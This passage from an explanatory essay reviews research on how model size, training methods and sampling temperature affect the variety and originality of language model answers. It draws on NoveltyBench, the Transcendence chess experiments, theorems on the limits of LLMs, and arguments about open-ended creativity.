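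| Model | Different answers in ten | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The smallest Llama model gave the widest variety of answers but had the lowest usefulness score, so many of its answers were probably bad. Bad answers cannot explain why the smaller Gemma models were more varied, because both variety and usefulness fell as Gemma's size increased. Larger models were not always less varied than smaller ones. The largest Llama model was more varied than the one with 70 billion weights, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models also come from three releases,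 so size may not be the only difference between them.

*NoveltyBench* also compares the models with people. The paper's eight authors each answered 100 of the prompts, and together they gave more varied answers than most of the models. They expected their answers to be less varied than the general public's because they all worked or studied at the same institution. But they knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged them to be original.

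Other studies show that the trend depends on which kind of variety is measured. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) compared stories written by Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The variety of words rose with model size, the variety of meaning stayed about the same, and the variety of sentence structure declined only above 7 billion weights. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that larger models are often less diverse, but in this comparison that was true only of sentence structure. Guo and colleagues measured variety across stories written for different prompts, so a model could score well even if it always wrote the same story for the same prompt.

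*No Single Best Model for Diversity* measures quality and originality separately on the 100 hand-written prompts from NoveltyBench. Larger models gave better answers but fewer unique ones, so the medium-sized Llama 8B and Qwen 14B did best on a measure that combined the two. On simple questions with a known set of answers, size made little difference, except that the smallest Qwen model did worse.

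The evidence therefore supports the second half of the prediction for the range of ideas in answers to one prompt. Most of that evidence comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and different post-training data could produce a different trend.

### Changing what a larger model learns

If larger models lose variety because they fit narrow examples more closely, training them on something else should change the trend. Springer and colleagues tried this by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let $z$ be the idea behind an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The post-training examples then have the distribution

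$$P^{*}(y\mid x)=\sum_z R^{*}(z\mid x)\,Q^{*}(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is how often each idea appears, and the second is how the examples express it. Ordinary SFT teaches the model both. The researchers wanted to keep the second and replace the first with $R(z\mid x)$, the idea frequencies the model had learned in pretraining.

To do this, they put a short description before each document during pretraining. One description gives the topic as family relationships, the domain as literature and the action as departure. During SFT, the description comes between the prompt and the answer and is excluded from the loss. The finished model first writes a description, then an answer that matches it. In the running example, it would choose among the ideas A, B and C with roughly the base model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but write about each one as well as a fine-tuned assistant would.

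On the story test, this method closed about 85% of the gap between a base model with 2.5 billion weights and its post-trained version. Variety also rose with model size and with the number of SFT examples, whereas under ordinary SFT it fell with both. A larger model trained on the next-token loss is therefore not necessarily less varied than a smaller one.

The method has to begin in pretraining, so developers cannot apply it to a finished model. Supervised fine-tuning can still change how often the model produces the descriptions, even if they are left out of the loss, because it changes the weights that produce them. The largest of these models was far smaller than today's leading ones.

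### Proofs about models of any size

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that some failures will remain however large models become. Their first theorem uses diagonalisation. They list every model a computer could run and every question someone could ask. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

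The theorem is true but has little to do with training objectives, because it applies to every computer program, including untrained ones. Its proof also defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, whereas the capital of Germany is Berlin whatever a model answers. A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof picks the model to contradict on question $k$ by the rule $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so it establishes only one error per model. A rule that returns to each model infinitely often would repair the proof.

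Another of their theorems shows that a model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many errors on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. The proof does not apply to a model that sometimes says "I don't know".

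The paper's result about arbitrary facts is more relevant to real models. If $m$ facts follow no pattern, the number of examples needed to learn them grows at least in proportion to $m$. More text and more weights help a model learn such facts, as long as the text contains them.

### How a predictor can beat its authors

A predictor that copies its authors' mistakes might seem unable to surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show when it can. They model the training data as the work of $k$ experts, each equally likely to have written the answer to any given question. The optimum of next-token prediction is then the average of their answer distributions:

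$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

A model that samples from this average at temperature 1 gets the average of the experts' scores, so even a perfect predictor does no better than the best expert. A low temperature can let the model outperform the best expert, because choosing the most likely answer works like a majority vote.

Suppose three chess players face three kinds of position, each with four possible moves, one of which is best. Each player always finds the best move in one kind of position, a different one for each player, and picks at random in the other two. Each player is then right half of the time on average. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two each pick it a quarter of the time, so the best move has a probability of 0.5 in their combined distribution and the other moves have about 0.17 each. A predictor that has learned this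 distribution picks the best move 50% of the time at temperature 1, 75% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0.

Low temperature can improve on the three players because they make different mistakes. If two of them always make the same bad move in some position, that move has a probability of 0.67, and a predictor at temperature 0 will make it every time. Low temperature can also improve on a single author who knows the right answer but sometimes makes random mistakes.

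The researchers tested the theory by training transformers with 50 million weights to predict the text of games from the chess site Lichess, one character at a time. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' strength. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

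At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of any player in their training data. The third model did not surpass the players in its training data.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to judge the moves of the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%, but raised its average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%. The chance of winning hardly changed in most positions, but rose by more than five percentage points in a few. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

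The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. If players rated 1500 share the same misunderstandings, a majority vote among them cannot correct the resulting errors.

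That explanation fits the theory, but it is based on three models. None finished significantly above 1500, so the ceiling may instead come from their small size or from playing without a board. Training larger networks on the same games would help decide between the two explanations.

The experiment also shows a conflict between accuracy and variety, because a temperature low enough to remove blunders also removes uncommon good moves. In the running example, a model at temperature 0 always answers A. If A is correct, the model is more accurate than the people who wrote its training data, but if only the specialists know the answer and they say C, it is always wrong. Preference optimisation with a weak KL penalty has the same advantage and drawback.

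A model may not need a low temperature to outscore the people it imitates if the question indicates which of them to imitate. Suppose a chemist and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own subject and 30% in the other, so each would score 60% on an exam covering both equally. If chemists write most of the text about chemistry and lawyers most of the text about law, a model that imitates the usual author on each subject would score close to 90%. *Transcendence* excludes this case by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and leaves it for future work. This case may matter more for general assistants, because they learn from people with very different knowledge.

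The researchers write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

### Answers that nobody has written

After about the sixteenth move, most chess positions occur only once even in a large collection of games, so the chess models constantly had to choose moves in positions they had never seen. This is evidence against the idea that a text predictor only looks up old answers, although a new position may still require only a familiar kind of move.

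Mathematics provides a stricter test. If a language model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof or chosen the most common of several existing ones. The proof may still combine known definitions and lemmas, but so do nearly all human proofs, so calling it a remix for that reason does not show that the model is limited.

Such results need several checks. A program such as Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. If the proof has not been formalized, experts have to read all of it. In both cases, people also have to search the literature, since an earlier paper may already contain the proof.

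A new and correct proof from a language model would not show which training stage made it possible. Pretraining may have supplied the lemmas, and reinforcement learning may have made the model better at connecting them. Much of the success may also come from generating thousands of attempts and using a checker to discard the invalid ones. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, the same number of attempts and the same checker.

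### Can a fixed objective lead to open-ended creation?

Some critics accept that a trained system can produce a new result, but doubt that a fixed objective can keep leading to new ideas indefinitely. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made a version of this argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argued that the steps towards a great discovery often look nothing like the discovery itself, so a search that rewards only visible progress towards the goal discards them. In their experiments with simulated mazes, robots rewarded for ending up somewhere new found the exit much more reliably than robots rewarded for getting closer to it, which often ended up in dead ends.

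The physicist David Deutsch argues that creative thinkers propose explanations, criticise them, and can even reject the standards they first used to judge ideas. A program that only maximises a score given to it cannot decide that the score was a mistake.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, called a system open-ended for an observer if its products keep becoming harder to predict from what the observer already knows, but easier to predict once the observer has studied more of them. Random noise fails the second condition because studying it doesn't help. A model of a fixed body of text eventually fails the first, because an observer who completely learns the distribution of that text will find nothing new in it.

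Stanley and Lehman's objection, unlike the other two, is about how a search finds answers. It applies best to reinforcement learning on hard problems, where a nearly correct proof and nonsense both get a reward of zero. It applies less well to next-token prediction, which rewards progress on every kind of text rather than progress toward one distant goal.

Their own experiment also suggests a reply, because a rule that rewards novelty is a fixed objective. Suppose an answer earns 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the system has already given it. At first, answers A, B and C all earn 1, but once the system has given A, another A earns only 1/2. The formula stays the same, but the best next answer depends on which answers the system has already given. The originality score in Nagarajan and colleagues' toy tasks works similarly. The hard part is checking that answers are valid, because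 nonsense is nearly always new and would otherwise score well.

Deutsch's objection overlooks the fact that a finished model is no longer being optimised for its training objective. A user can ask the model to criticise the standards raters used to judge its answers, or to work towards a goal no developer had in mind, and it can do so without any change to its weights. Deutsch could reply that the new goal still comes from the user, and that a model which questions a standard because someone asked it to has not rejected anything for itself.

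Hughes and colleagues' argument is strongest for a model with fixed weights that receives no new information. No human could try every possible prompt, but the model's answers may become predictable after far fewer. The argument does not apply to a model that runs experiments, receives the results and keeps a record for later attempts, because each result can contain information that was not in the model's training text. Hughes and colleagues expect open-ended systems to come from combining language models with such methods.
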